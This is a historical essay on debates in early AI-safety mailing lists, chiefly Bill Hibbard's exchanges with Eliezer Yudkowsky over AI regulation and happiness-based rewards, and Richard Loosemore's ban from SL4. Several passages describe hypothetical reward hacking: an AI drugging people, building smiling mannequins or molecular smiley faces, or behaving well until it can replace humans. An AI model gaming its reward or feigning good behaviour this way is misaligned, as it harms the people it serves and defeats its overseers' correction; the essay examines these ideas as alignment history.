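James Hughes, a sociologist on the left of the movement, directly accused Extropians of complacency in a paper that circulated in January 2002. He wrote that they "generally waved off" the dangers of new technology, and that the Singularity appealed to libertarians because it needed no collective action. Yudkowsky replied that he had been the most worried person in an earlier debate about runaway nanotechnology, and asked what Hughes thought the Singularity Institute was doing, "knitting sweaters?" Both answers are fair but limited. Yudkowsky's worry had led him to try to build AI sooner, and Hughes's criticism should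 have made him examine the assumption that this was the right response.

### The same people in January 2026

Yudkowsky eventually changed his mind on that point, but the others did not. In January 2026 he debated AI online with More, Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, another veteran of the list. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes the event, and its author openly sides with the enthusiasts. Yudkowsky argued that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, because nobody can inspect how these systems work. He now regards Friendly AI as a failed project and wants a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that refuse to comply.

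Max More replied that ageing is already killing everyone and that AI could help to stop it. Yudkowsky demanded near-perfect safety, but other participants wanted several layers of imperfect safeguards and defences that develop along with the threats. Sandberg had proposed something close to this in place of the Sysop. Yudkowsky has changed his mind about whether to build the machine, but he still thinks that humanity gets one chance and that somebody must be able to enforce the rules. His old opponents still distrust any plan that depends on a single safeguard.

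They are also unsure who thought of what. According to Mindplex, Sandberg and Yudkowsky each said he might have invented the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that destroys humanity because it can use people's atoms to make paperclips. Mindplex credits Bostrom only with popularising the idea. Their memories can't settle who invented it, but Bostrom's comment about park benches dates from 1998.

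## Did criticism change the founder's ideas? Bill Hibbard on SL4, 2003 to 2006

Yudkowsky gave up the Sysop in 2001 because he couldn't explain it to his critics, and he never said they were right. A year and a half later, Bill Hibbard raised a more practical complaint. Hibbard wrote software that animates weather data at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and he had published a book on making superintelligent machines safe. He wanted governments to regulate AI, but Yudkowsky, then twenty-three, thought government involvement would make things worse.

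Twenty years later, Yudkowsky was asking governments for stricter controls than Hibbard had proposed. But the messages, most of which Hibbard kept on his website, show that the dispute was more complicated than SL4's founder dismissing the right answer in 2003.

### Who would own the strongest machines

Hibbard posted *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) to SL4 and a second AI list on 9 May, attacking the Singularity Institute's plan for making AI safe. Yudkowsky had predicted in the plan's main document, *Creating Friendly AI*, that any regulations Congress produced would be "completely unworkable". He also thought them unnecessary, because the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to handle the problem well.

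Hibbard thought this put too much trust in individuals. Researchers might have the ideas, but they had five-thousand-dollar computers on their desks, and the strongest AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers that only corporations and governments could afford. Corporations would build AI for profit, and governments would build it for political and military power. If a researcher refused to sell a breakthrough, the government could seize it, as it had tried to do with cryptography in the 1970s. Hibbard concluded that only a strong public movement could force corporations and governments to protect everyone's interests, and that doing so would require a government agency to monitor AI development.

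Hibbard also objected on technical grounds that the guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, and defined friendliness in a way that only a superintelligence could apply. The guidelines also left open what an AI should value while it was still learning. He thought this was politically dangerous because a rich organisation could fill the gaps however it liked.

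Yudkowsky replied the same night. He agreed that *Creating Friendly AI* was incomplete, and said he found this alarming and was working on it. He conceded nothing on politics. He thought that anyone who knew how to give an AI any set of values would also know how to give it fair ones, and that nobody with such a deep understanding of morality would use it for something "small and mean". He argued that anyone without that understanding would lose control of the machine and destroy the world, whatever their intentions, so people fighting over an AI's values were "fighting over who gets to commit suicide".

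He then listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard's politics depended on, and rejected them all. Hibbard replied to each on 11 May.

| Assumption, as Yudkowsky put it | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals | He never said "short-term"; an intelligent system understands long-term effects |
| An AI's power depends on its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory | Algorithms matter too, but nobody can keep them secret from powerful organisations |
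| There is no hard takeoff and no "first" AI | He had not said this |
| Giving an AI any chosen morality is easy | He had not said this either |
| Officials can look at a design and tell whether it is safe | They do it for nuclear power, though it won't be simple |
| Builders and the public will want different values in an AI, and this conflict matters more than the builders' skill | AIs built for profit may enrich their owners at everyone else's expense, and AIs built for military victory may kill many people |

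Hibbard accepted only the second and the last more or less as stated. Their main disagreement was over the last. Yudkowsky ruled out an owner who could control an AI and would use it selfishly, only because he found such a person hard to believe in. But plenty of people with rare skills have used them badly, and many more have worked for an employer who did. Yudkowsky answered the point about employers by saying that the institute was a nonprofit and "I am not for sale at any price". He added that he controlled only his own choices, which somewhat supports Hibbard's argument that other people's choices need to be controlled.

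In the reply, Yudkowsky agreed that the biggest computers posed the greatest danger, though for a different reason. He feared that people with enough computing power could produce an AI by brute force, without understanding it. That is a good argument for limiting computing power, but he didn't draw that conclusion in public until twenty years later.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher on the list, suggested that the real disagreement was about speed. Inspectors would arrive too late if one system suddenly improved itself beyond human control, but they would have time to work if AI came gradually. Hibbard agreed on 26 May that speed mattered. He expected a very fast rise eventually, but only years or decades after the first intelligent machines, which he thought were perhaps decades away.

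In the same message Hibbard set out three policies. Governments could prohibit AI, as the computer scientist Bill Joy had suggested in 2000. They could leave it alone, which Hibbard took to be the view of the institute and of most SL4 members. Or they could allow but regulate it. Hibbard thought that prohibition was technically impossible and that leaving AI unregulated would almost certainly lead to an unsafe AI. He also thought it was too early to start regulating, because nothing in 2003 came close to real intelligence and regulating mere experiments would be "counter-productive".

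### One enforceable regulation

Yudkowsky answered that day with a challenge that he said had "so far defeated every single proponent of AI regulation". He asked Hibbard to name one specific regulation, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity if the government tried to enforce it.

In his reply on 29 May, Hibbard admitted that he had no practical experience of politics, security or law enforcement, and said he expected professionals to improve on his draft. His one-sentence rule required any machine that learned and could perform at least N mathematical operations a second to start with human happiness as its only source of reward. An algorithm trained by experts in human behaviour would measure happiness from faces, voices and body language. Based on the opinions of various experts, he guessed that N should be about 10^15. He wanted the threshold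 to exempt ordinary software but cover anything much cleverer than a person.

Most of the message was about enforcement. In the strict version, only a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could build learning machines above the limit, apart from dull applications that inspectors had exempted. Computer chips are everywhere, but few factories make them, so the government could have manufacturers put a control in every powerful chip. The chip would stop if it detected that it was in a large cluster working on one tightly connected problem, unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. The government could also ban open sales of the strongest chips and reserve them for inspected server centres. Police would recruit informers, since an ambitious AI project needs many people and some of them will quarrel. Treaties would forbid military use, and an international body modelled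 on the International Atomic Energy Agency would coordinate inspections.

A looser version would also license private projects. Inspectors would work within the design teams, and the designers would have to convince them that the system complied.

Hibbard also listed ways his plan might fail. Somebody might reach human-level intelligence with a ten-thousandth of the computing power he had assumed, or Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2s and hire some gifted designers. He didn't think any plan could cover every case, and said his argument rested on the danger of having no regulation, not on confidence in his own plan.

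Yudkowsky replied about an hour and a half later. In the part that Hibbard preserved, he wrote that democracy gives people "faith and the illusion of infallibility", and that Congress couldn't understand how little it knew. He added that Hibbard had just demonstrated how democratic control would get everyone killed, referring to the reward for happiness. In passages Hibbard quoted in his reply the next day, Yudkowsky thought that the rule would be satisfied by "euphoride", an imaginary bliss drug, or by "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy expressions. He expected the AI to behave well until it was strong enough to replace people, and then to replace them.

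Hibbard thought an intelligent machine would know better. A baby first loves its mother for warmth, milk and smiles, and later gains a rich understanding of her. He thought an AI would similarly come to connect human happiness with family, freedom and useful work. The sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but it had never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recorder.

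This is a weak reply, because Hibbard loves his wife, and the machine is only trying to obtain a signal. But the proposed regulation combined a goal for the AI with a system for finding out who was building one, and Yudkowsky's objection about the mannequins applied only to the goal. In the passages that survive, he attacked the goal and the competence of Congress, and didn't mention chip controls, server centres or inspectors. He did remark that if he were "given to trying to pass regulations, which I'm not", he would ban Hibbard's design, and such a ban would also have needed inspectors.

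### Collective Volition

In 2004 Yudkowsky replaced his theory of friendliness with one he called Collective Volition. An AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and would act on the wishes that converged. Hibbard criticised this theory too, in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (Hibbard, 2005). But he began by calling it an improvement, and it no longer used the undefined words he had complained about.

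He was critical of the politics, though. Yudkowsky had again advised people not to fight over an AI's design, and Hibbard took this to mean the institute had to build the first true AI. He doubted that it could outrun Google, Microsoft, IBM, the Japanese government and the US Department of Defense. Even if it did, he thought the American government would take over the project and threaten to jail anyone who continued it. Hibbard said this had happened to George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee who had applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977.

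Hibbard's best objection was to the safeguard, under which the system was supposed to decide against creating a superintelligence if people's wishes failed to converge. He asked how that would stop anyone else from creating one. A careful group that followed this rule would only stop its own work, and since Yudkowsky had advised his followers to stay out of politics, they would have no other way to slow the other groups.

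Other parts of the critique are less convincing. Gödel's incompleteness theorem says that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic can't prove some true statements. The physicist Roger Penrose had argued from this that a machine based on such a system must be less capable than a person. Hibbard thought this would probably apply to the institute's AI, because the institute planned to prove mathematically that the AI would keep its goals. But Penrose's argument works only if people can tell that the system is consistent, and for a complicated system they usually can't.

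Hibbard raised politics again in May 2006, just before the Singularity Summit, a public conference at Stanford. In *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (Hibbard, 2006), he complained that none of the speakers favoured government regulation and suggested James Hughes, the sociologist who had accused the Extropians of complacency, as a speaker. Hughes replied that regulation had indeed received too little attention. On the same day Hibbard sent the organisers *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Hibbard, 2006). He asked whether the institute meant to build AI before anyone else and "take over the world before governments have time to react", and, if not, how anybody would enforce its design without a government. Wei Dai and Oliver Habryka were still arguing about the first question in 2025.

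### The smiley faces

A month later Yudkowsky posted drafts of two chapters for a book edited by Nick Bostrom and asked readers to report gross mistakes. The chapter on AI quoted a 2001 article by Hibbard as an example of technical failure. Hibbard had proposed there building machines that learn to recognise human happiness, then hard-wiring what they learned into more intelligent machines as their basic emotion. Yudkowsky asked whether such an AI would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces.

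Hibbard complained on 5 June 2006 that Yudkowsky had compared his idea to a primitive neural network, assumed an incompetent version of it, and ignored his later work. By 2004 he had proposed two layers of learning. One would keep learning what counts as happiness, with human agreement as its reward, and the other would learn how to produce it.

Yudkowsky offered to add a footnote linking to any reply Hibbard wrote. He said he had picked Hibbard because the book's editors wanted him to quote specific people, and Hibbard had put the idea in a "peer-reviewed AI journal". That description seems to have been wrong. The article appeared in *Computer Graphics*, a publication for graphics specialists, and Hibbard later called it a column. Hibbard didn't correct the point at the time, and Yudkowsky called the journal peer-reviewed again two years later.

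The comparison that had annoyed Hibbard comes from an old story, which may not be true. The US Army trains a neural network on photographs of forests, some with camouflaged tanks in them. The network sorts new photographs from the same collection perfectly, but fails in the field because the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the network had learned to recognise clouds.

On 12 June Yudkowsky explained how he thought the story applied to smiles. He agreed that a superintelligence could easily tell a molecular smiley face from a smiling person, since any two different images are easy to tell apart. The difficulty, he said, is getting the machine to sort them into the categories its designers had in mind, and the images don't contain that information.

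Suppose, for example, that a picture has only three features, each present or absent. There are 2^3 = 8 possible pictures and 2^8 = 256 ways of sorting them into smiles and non-smiles. If a teacher labels five of the pictures, 2^3 = 8 of the 256 ways still fit every label, and they differ only on the three unlabelled pictures. More computing power won't show which of the eight the teacher meant. Which one the learner picks depends on how it generalises. Yudkowsky later gave the figures for a black-and-white image 256 pixels on each side. There are 2^65,536 such images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them, so any realistic set of labels leaves open how to sort nearly all the images.

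Hibbard replied on 15 June that people learn each other's categories all the time. He argued that an intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with the human consensus will learn that consensus, and that people clearly agree that a molecular smiley face isn't a human being. In his public *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), he accused Yudkowsky of assuming a machine intelligent enough to conquer the galaxy but unable to recognise a face.

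Hibbard was right that people learn categories from a few examples, and today's AI systems can easily tell a cartoon smile from a real one. But his charge of contradiction fails on his own principles. In 2003 he had told the list that values and intelligence are independent, and in his reply he praised reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards, because it separates a machine's motives from its means. A machine can therefore understand exactly what people mean by a smile and still want whatever its reward mechanism counts as one. Yudkowsky thought the two-layer version only moved the problem, since the machine could make tiny loudspeakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!"

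Hibbard gave some ground on 7 June, when he repudiated the hard-wired recognition of emotions but kept human happiness as the basic reward. He also asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger design. It would score dead people as maximally unhappy, so that the machine had no reason to kill miserable people, and it would average happiness over the population, so that the machine couldn't raise its score by breeding more people. Yudkowsky compared this to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. The comparison was rude, but a designer who needs a separate patch for each disaster has good reason to worry about disasters nobody has thought of.

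Hibbard's proposed regulation of 2003 looks worse in this light. It called for a fixed algorithm, trained in advance, as the source of reward. If Congress had passed it as written, the law would have required every powerful learning machine in the country to use a design that Hibbard had repudiated by 2006.

### What Hibbard conceded

In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard admitted that every version of his idea he had published between 2001 and 2008 was wrong, because an AI rewarded for people's satisfaction would alter people to make them easier to satisfy. He credited this criticism to a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter, who works on the mathematical theory of AI, and a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey. He still thought the argument about smiley faces was an error, but said it was now moot.

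Yudkowsky had made the same criticism nine years earlier. His objection of May 2003 began with euphoride, a bliss drug that would alter people so that they were easier to satisfy, and then turned to the mannequins. Hibbard answered both in a single sentence about his wife. The argument then centred on the mannequins and, later, the smiley faces. These are more memorable than the drug, but a critic can reply that no intelligent machine would make such a silly mistake. That reply doesn't work against the drug example, because a machine that drugs people has recognised them correctly.

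Academic standing may be part of why Hibbard accepted the point from Hutter and Dewey after refusing it from an amateur. But they also wrote in the mathematical language he had begun to use himself, and neither had called his ideas fatal on a mailing list.

Hibbard put his repair in a paper of 2012 and explained it at length in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014). The old design scored a possible future by asking how the people living in it would rate it. The new design asks how people as they are now would rate it:

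old score of future *w* = average rating of *w* by the people in *w*

new score of future *w* = average rating of *w* by people today

Suppose an AI can either cure most diseases or operate on everybody's brain. After the cures, people would rate their lives at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and people today would give that future the same rating. After the operations, everybody would rate their lives at 1, but people today would rate that future at 0.05. The old design uses the future people's ratings and chooses the operations, while the new one uses the ratings of people today and chooses the cures. The new design depends on the AI accurately modeling what people today would say. Hibbard wanted it to keep updating that model as human values change, which he admitted might carry some risk.

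*Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize* (Hobson, 2012) reports that the Singularity Institute gave Hibbard a prize for his paper *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, and the title page of his 2014 book lists him under MIRI as well as his university. An organisation that punished dissent would hardly have done this, although by then it was rewarding his technical work and not his politics.

In his 2008 Overcoming Bias essay *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky used Hibbard's 2001 proposal to illustrate a general fallacy. He remarked that nobody has to pass a professional test before talking about the morality of AI, and he linked to their discussion with the comment "You already got the important parts." He dismissed Hibbard's 2004 revision in two sentences near the end. The essay's technical criticism is good and clear, but readers who relied on the essay would have known Hibbard only for the smiley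 faces and would not have heard of his inspectors and chip controls.

### What Yudkowsky changed

Yudkowsky's technical theory changed quickly, partly in the direction of Hibbard's criticism. Hibbard complained about undefined terms in 2003, and he said the 2004 theory had got rid of them. In June 2006, five years after *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky told him that he couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal in it that he would still call correct, except perhaps a standard piece of probability theory. There is little sign that Hibbard caused this change, though, because Yudkowsky had described the document as incomplete from his first reply onwards.

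The founder took about twenty years to change his mind on politics. *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012) shows that the institute's position had begun to shift before that. Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, wanted to slow down AI research and speed up work on safety. He suggested persuading leading researchers to stop, or getting governments to treat superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, although he feared that this might start an arms race. Hibbard thought slowing down was impossible because too many companies, armies and investors wanted faster progress. He still believed the greater danger was an AI that served a few rich people well. Muehlhauser was just as worried about well-meaning people who didn't take unintended consequences seriously.

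In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine that governments should shut down all large clusters of AI chips. He wanted them to cap the computing power used to train any AI, lower the cap over the years, and track every AI chip sold. He wanted no exceptions for governments or armies, and said countries should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, suggested a ban on owning more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. That November MIRI's technical governance team published a draft international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require countries to report those above 10^22 in advance.

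Hibbard had proposed much of this in his 2003 message. He too set a threshold in computing power, called for control of chips and inspection of the most powerful ones, and asked for an international body. His limit is also surprisingly close to the one Yudkowsky proposed in 2025. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Hibbard's limit was therefore about one H100, and Yudkowsky's is roughly eight.

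Modern rules usually count the total number of operations in a training run and not the speed of the machine. A machine running at Hibbard's limit for a year would perform:

10^15 operations per second × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 3 × 10^22 operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Crossing that threshold brings extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents, but not a ban. A machine at Hibbard's limit would need more than 300 years to reach it, about 32 years to reach the level at which MIRI would ban training, and less than four months to reach the level at which MIRI would require a report.

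Hibbard badly underestimated how disruptive his limit on computing speed would be. He expected ordinary chips to level off at around 10^12 operations a second and wanted to restrict anything faster, so he thought his rules would barely affect the computer industry. A PlayStation 5 runs at about ten times that speed. Enforcing his plan today would mean inspecting private homes or, more likely, raising the limit.

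### Whether deference caused the delay

Yudkowsky did not end up agreeing with Hibbard. In 2003, Hibbard set out three policies: leaving AI alone, regulating it, and prohibiting it. He supported regulation, because he wanted the state to make owners give their AIs decent values. Yudkowsky moved from leaving AI alone to prohibiting it, at least until somebody knows how to make it safe. He thinks nobody can reliably give an AI any values with current methods, so it makes no difference who owns it. Since 2003, he has feared people who build what they don't understand, but he no longer hopes that his own side will build a safe AI first.

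Yudkowsky was right that the reward for happiness would fail, and that a law requiring it would have been dangerous. Hibbard was right that rich organisations would build the strongest systems on enormous computers, and that a small nonprofit would not beat them to it. He was also right that careful builders need a way to stop careless ones, and Yudkowsky had no good answer to that while he ruled out politics.

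It is much harder to show that the rest of SL4 ignored regulation because Yudkowsky did. Hibbard thought most members opposed it, but he didn't count them, and no member cites Yudkowsky's opinion as a reason in the messages he preserved. He complained that Yudkowsky and another member, Samantha Atkins, showed contempt for the democratic process, and said it reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s. Distrust of government was also older than SL4. Many subscribers had come from the largely libertarian Extropians list and would have thought Congress incompetent without Yudkowsky's influence.

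It is also unclear whether there was much of a delay. Hibbard himself thought regulation should wait until machines showed real intelligence, which he expected to take decades. Governments began to legislate about powerful AI roughly twenty years later, after chatbots had alarmed the public, much as he had predicted. Even with SL4's backing in 2003, he probably would not have got a law passed.

The field more likely lost the chance to prepare. Two decades of work on verifying what chips are doing or drafting a treaty would have been useful by 2023, and so would allies in government. Benson-Tilsen's complaint that the field neglected persuasion applies here, and idea authority explains the neglect better than deference does. Yudkowsky had set the terms on which the list discussed regulation. Supporters of regulation had to produce an enforceable rule on demand, and when Hibbard did, the discussion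 turned to its weakest clause. Yudkowsky, meanwhile, could admit that his own theory was unfinished and keep working on it.

Hibbard was still pursuing the subject in 2019. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (Hibbard, 2019), he wrote that humanity needs mandatory standards for AI and that he suspected companies of promoting voluntary standards to avoid mandatory ones. He said his prize-winning paper had been "largely forgotten", but he took comfort from finding similar ideas in a new book by Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook.

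## Did list owners silence critics? Richard Loosemore's ban from SL4

Hibbard criticised Yudkowsky on SL4 for three years without being removed. But in August 2006 Yudkowsky, who owned the list, banned Richard Loosemore after the two quarrelled about a psychology experiment. Loosemore had a background in cognitive science and later taught mathematics and physics at Wells College in New York State. The ban is the best-known case from the early forums of an owner removing a critic of his own ideas, and people on LessWrong were still arguing about it seven years later.

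### A question about a bank teller

In May 2006 an SL4 member, Bob Seidensticker, asked Yudkowsky what he thought of the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions. Yudkowsky answered with part of a draft book chapter on errors in judging risk. It described an experiment in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told students about an imaginary woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students had to say which of these was more probable:

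1. Linda works as a bank teller and takes part in the feminist movement.
2. Linda works as a bank teller.

Of 142 students, 85% chose the first. That can't be right if they took the words literally, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. For any two claims A and B:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman thought people judge how closely Linda resembles each description and report that as a probability. Yudkowsky thought futurists make the same error, because each vivid detail makes a forecast more convincing but less likely to come true. He complained that Kurzweil's latest book had "far, far too many details to be true", but admitted he hadn't shown any particular detail to be wrong.

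About two hours later, Loosemore (2006) suggested in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy* that the students had understood the question differently. In ordinary conversation, someone offered a choice between "a bank teller" and "a bank teller and a feminist" will probably take the first to mean "a bank teller and not a feminist". On that reading, the students were comparing two separate groups, and feminist bank tellers are the larger group whenever more than half of the bank tellers who fit Linda's description are feminists. Suppose that 5% of women like Linda are bank tellers and 80% of those are feminists. Then 4% are feminist bank tellers and 1% are bank tellers who aren't feminists, so the students' answer was correct for the question as they understood it.

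Loosemore saw that this reading doesn't work for every example in Yudkowsky's message. In one, a group of students estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Another group estimated the chance of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood, and gave higher figures. Neither group saw the other's question, so neither could have inferred anything from the contrast. Loosemore suggested that the first group had never thought of earthquakes, while the second assumed that the earthquake would cause a flood and estimated only the chance of a deadly earthquake.

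Yudkowsky's explanation was much the same. He had written that the extra detail may supply a plausible cause "where no cause comes readily to mind". He and Loosemore roughly agreed about what the students were doing, but disagreed about whether to call it irrational.

Loosemore's argument went beyond the Linda problem. He thought that human thinking uses powerful methods that don't involve calculating probabilities, and that these methods look stupid in the experiments because the setting is artificial. He argued that a researcher who believed good thinking is just the correct handling of probabilities would build AI on that belief and overlook any evidence against it. He named nobody, but Yudkowsky fitted the description better than anyone else on the list.

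### What the experiments show

Loosemore said that his reading of the Linda question needed to be tested and that somebody might already have done so. Tversky and Kahneman had tested it in the 1983 paper that Yudkowsky cited. In one version, they changed the second option to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", which is very close to the wording Loosemore thought a careful questioner would use. The error became less common, but 57% of the students still made it.

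The researchers also gave a medical version to doctors, most of whom rated a combination of two symptoms as likelier than one of the two alone. The doctors might have taken the single symptom to mean "this symptom and no other", so the researchers asked how they had read it. Of the 62 who answered, 60 said they had taken it to mean that the symptom was among those the patient had.

Another experiment in Yudkowsky's message leaves even less room for a misunderstanding. A die has four green faces and two red ones, and somebody will roll it 20 times. The player picks one of these sequences and wins $25 if it turns up on successive rolls:

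1. RGRRR
2. GRGRRR
3. GRRRRR

The second sequence is the first with a green in front, so it can't appear unless the first does. In 20 rolls, the first has about one chance in eight of appearing and the second about one in twelve. Yet 65% of the 125 students who played for real money chose the second, which contains more green and so looks more typical of the die. When the researchers explained why the first was better, 76% of subjects agreed and switched. People who had interpreted the question in another sensible way would have had less reason to switch.

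In 2004 Katya Tentori and colleagues tested the conversational reading again, using the hair and eye colour of a random Scandinavian. They listed "blond hair", "blond hair and blue eyes" and "blond hair and not blue eyes" as separate options. The third option gave people little reason to read "not blue eyes" into the first, but many still chose "blond hair and blue eyes".

Loosemore's particular explanation therefore accounts for at most some of the errors. But his general view, that the subjects were being cleverer than the test allowed, had serious supporters. In 1999 Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argued that people answering the Linda question often take "probable" to mean something like "plausible" or "believable", for which the conjunction rule doesn't hold. When they asked how many women like Linda would be bank tellers, and how many would be feminist bank tellers, only a small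 minority got it wrong. Tversky and Kahneman had seen a similar effect in a question about heart attacks, where the error rate fell from 65% to 25% when they asked for a number out of 100 men instead of a percentage.

Hertwig and Kahneman then ran experiments together in 2001, with Barbara Mellers as referee, and found that people still made the error in some versions of the "how many" question. They continued to disagree about what this meant. In 2010 Gary Charness and colleagues found that small payments for a correct answer made the error much less common, and that letting people discuss the question in groups of two or three reduced it further.

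Yudkowsky was right on the point that started the quarrel. But the experts had not agreed on how much human irrationality the Linda problem reveals, and no experiment on students could settle the larger question of whether an AI should be built around probabilities.

### How the argument became personal

Loosemore and his opponents had already been short with each other in October 2005, when he was arguing against a "logic" approach to AI. Michael Wilson, another member, defended building AI like conventional software, so that its designers could prove things about its behaviour. He thought this would also use the available computers more efficiently than imitating anything organic. Loosemore protested that he didn't hold the view Wilson was describing, and Wilson said it followed from what Loosemore had written. On efficiency, Loosemore's side has held up much better, since today's strongest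 AI systems are enormous trained networks whose behaviour nobody can prove much about.

The Linda argument resumed in August 2006. Yudkowsky told Loosemore that his reading was an old one, "disconfirmed a dozen ways from Tuesday", and that he should read the literature before making up interpretations. He recommended a standard collection of papers, *Judgment Under Uncertainty*. Loosemore replied that he had discussed these matters at length with specialists in human reasoning, and that several of them disagreed with Yudkowsky.

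Loosemore also reported trying the dice gamble himself and choosing the second sequence. He said he had been in a hurry and had noticed the proportions of red and green but not that one sequence was shorter. He offered this as evidence that something other than stupidity caused the answer. Yudkowsky pointed out on 25 August that Tversky and Kahneman said people do judge by the proportions, and that anyone who had read much of their work would have recognised this. The criticism was fair, and it damaged Loosemore's claim to know the subject more than anything else in the exchange.

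Yudkowsky checked Loosemore's experts much less carefully. He looked up two of them, Mike Oaksford and Philip Johnson-Laird, saw nothing by them on heuristics and biases (the field that Tversky and Kahneman founded), and concluded that Loosemore had never heard of the field. But Loosemore had mentioned Johnson-Laird as someone whose work he criticised. He had also said that, as far as he understood them, Philip Tetlock and Mellers would sympathise with his position. Mellers had refereed the experiments on this fallacy five years earlier. Loosemore may not have known that, but if Yudkowsky had looked her up, he would have found someone in the field.

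Yudkowsky had evidently read the paper that described the "whether or not" experiment, and he could have ended the argument about wording by summarizing the experiment in two sentences. He told Loosemore to go and read instead. A year later, he went patiently through the controls in an Overcoming Bias essay called "Conjunction Controversy". Loosemore had almost four months to look for the experiment he said somebody might have done. But on 26 August, in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, Loosemore (2006) reposted his May message almost word for word, including that remark.

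### The ban

Loosemore says he then offered to accept the verdict of an outside expert, whom anyone on the list could suggest. He says Yudkowsky announced the ban only after this offer, and soon afterward forbade further discussion of the matter. The announcement is in SL4's August archive, and Loosemore could still post on the evening of the 26th, so the ban must have taken effect in the last days of the month.

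In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that he had banned Loosemore for claiming long experience in cognitive science and a thorough knowledge of the conjunction fallacy, "which was obviously false". Loosemore denies any dishonesty and accuses Yudkowsky of quoting him out of context to make him appear to say things he hadn't.

The charge had become more serious in a few days. On 25 August Yudkowsky had declined to say that Loosemore was bluffing. He thought Loosemore didn't know that the field existed, and so couldn't know that his reading in neighbouring fields didn't cover it. That is a charge of ignorance, which would have been an odd reason to ban someone from a list where amateurs discussed everything from physics to moral philosophy.

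Some people on LessWrong later thought Loosemore's request for an outside judge was obnoxious, because facts and logic should settle a scientific argument. That is a sensible general rule, but it doesn't fit this dispute well, because Yudkowsky had said he was only reporting the mainstream conclusions of an experimental science. An expert in that science could have checked this in an afternoon, and would very probably have sided with Yudkowsky on the narrow question of how people read the options.

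### What other members thought

Loosemore gave his account in a May 2012 comment on Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long public critique of the organisation. He said he had raised technical objections on SL4 in 2005 and 2006, above all to the assumption that a superintelligent AI would be driven by a "utility function", a rule that scores every possible outcome. He wrote that he was met with a string of attacks that ended in "slanderous denunciations" and a ban, and that for six years the institute's supporters had kept bringing up the ban to discredit him. He called the institute "cult-like" and said it ruthlessly suppressed dissent.

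Several people who replied had been on SL4 at the time. One said that Loosemore was obviously not a stupid troll and that Yudkowsky had called him one to avoid dealing with his arguments, and was disappointed that Yudkowsky had apparently never apologised. Another thought Yudkowsky was basically right about the science but that the ban was quite disproportionate, since a different member had wasted people's time for years without being banned. A third, who was sixteen in 2006 and couldn't follow all the technical details, was sure that Yudkowsky had not lied.

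Later readers of the archive were divided too. One who read the thread in 2012 decided that Loosemore mostly knew what he was talking about but seemed to argue dishonestly, or at least very imprecisely. Another thought the thread reflected poorly on both men, but that neither had done anything to deserve a ban and that nobody should ban someone they are personally arguing with.

The first of these witnesses also said that SL4 went quiet for months after the ban, probably because members were disgusted, and that many of them moved to a new list that Ben Goertzel set up. If so, the ban did SL4 a good deal of harm. But people often leave after a public row, whoever was right, and Overcoming Bias opened that November and gave many of the same people somewhere else to argue. Nobody seems to have counted the messages before and after the ban, although the archive makes this possible.

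Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, gave the most direct reply to Loosemore. The two had clashed a few weeks earlier on Facebook, where Loosemore complained that LessWrong had put all of his comments in a debate about consciousness "in the trash" within a day of Yudkowsky joining in. Muehlhauser answered that nobody had deleted anything. Readers had voted the comments down, and the site hides comments that score below −3 until somebody clicks on them. He added that readers had often voted up his own disagreements with Yudkowsky. He also called Loosemore's complaint misleading "to the point of being dishonest" and compared it to the messages that had got him banned from SL4. Loosemore objected that this was an attack on his character, and that shouting a speaker down is also a kind of censorship when a crowd does it.

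Under Karnofsky's post, Muehlhauser pointed out that this highly critical piece about the institute was now the most upvoted post in LessWrong's history. He said he would laugh harder than ever at people who called the site an Eliezer cult. Loosemore thought the votes proved nothing, because Karnofsky advised donors and the institute wanted their money. One member replied that most of the votes must have come from people who didn't work for the institute, and that plenty of them opposed donating to it.

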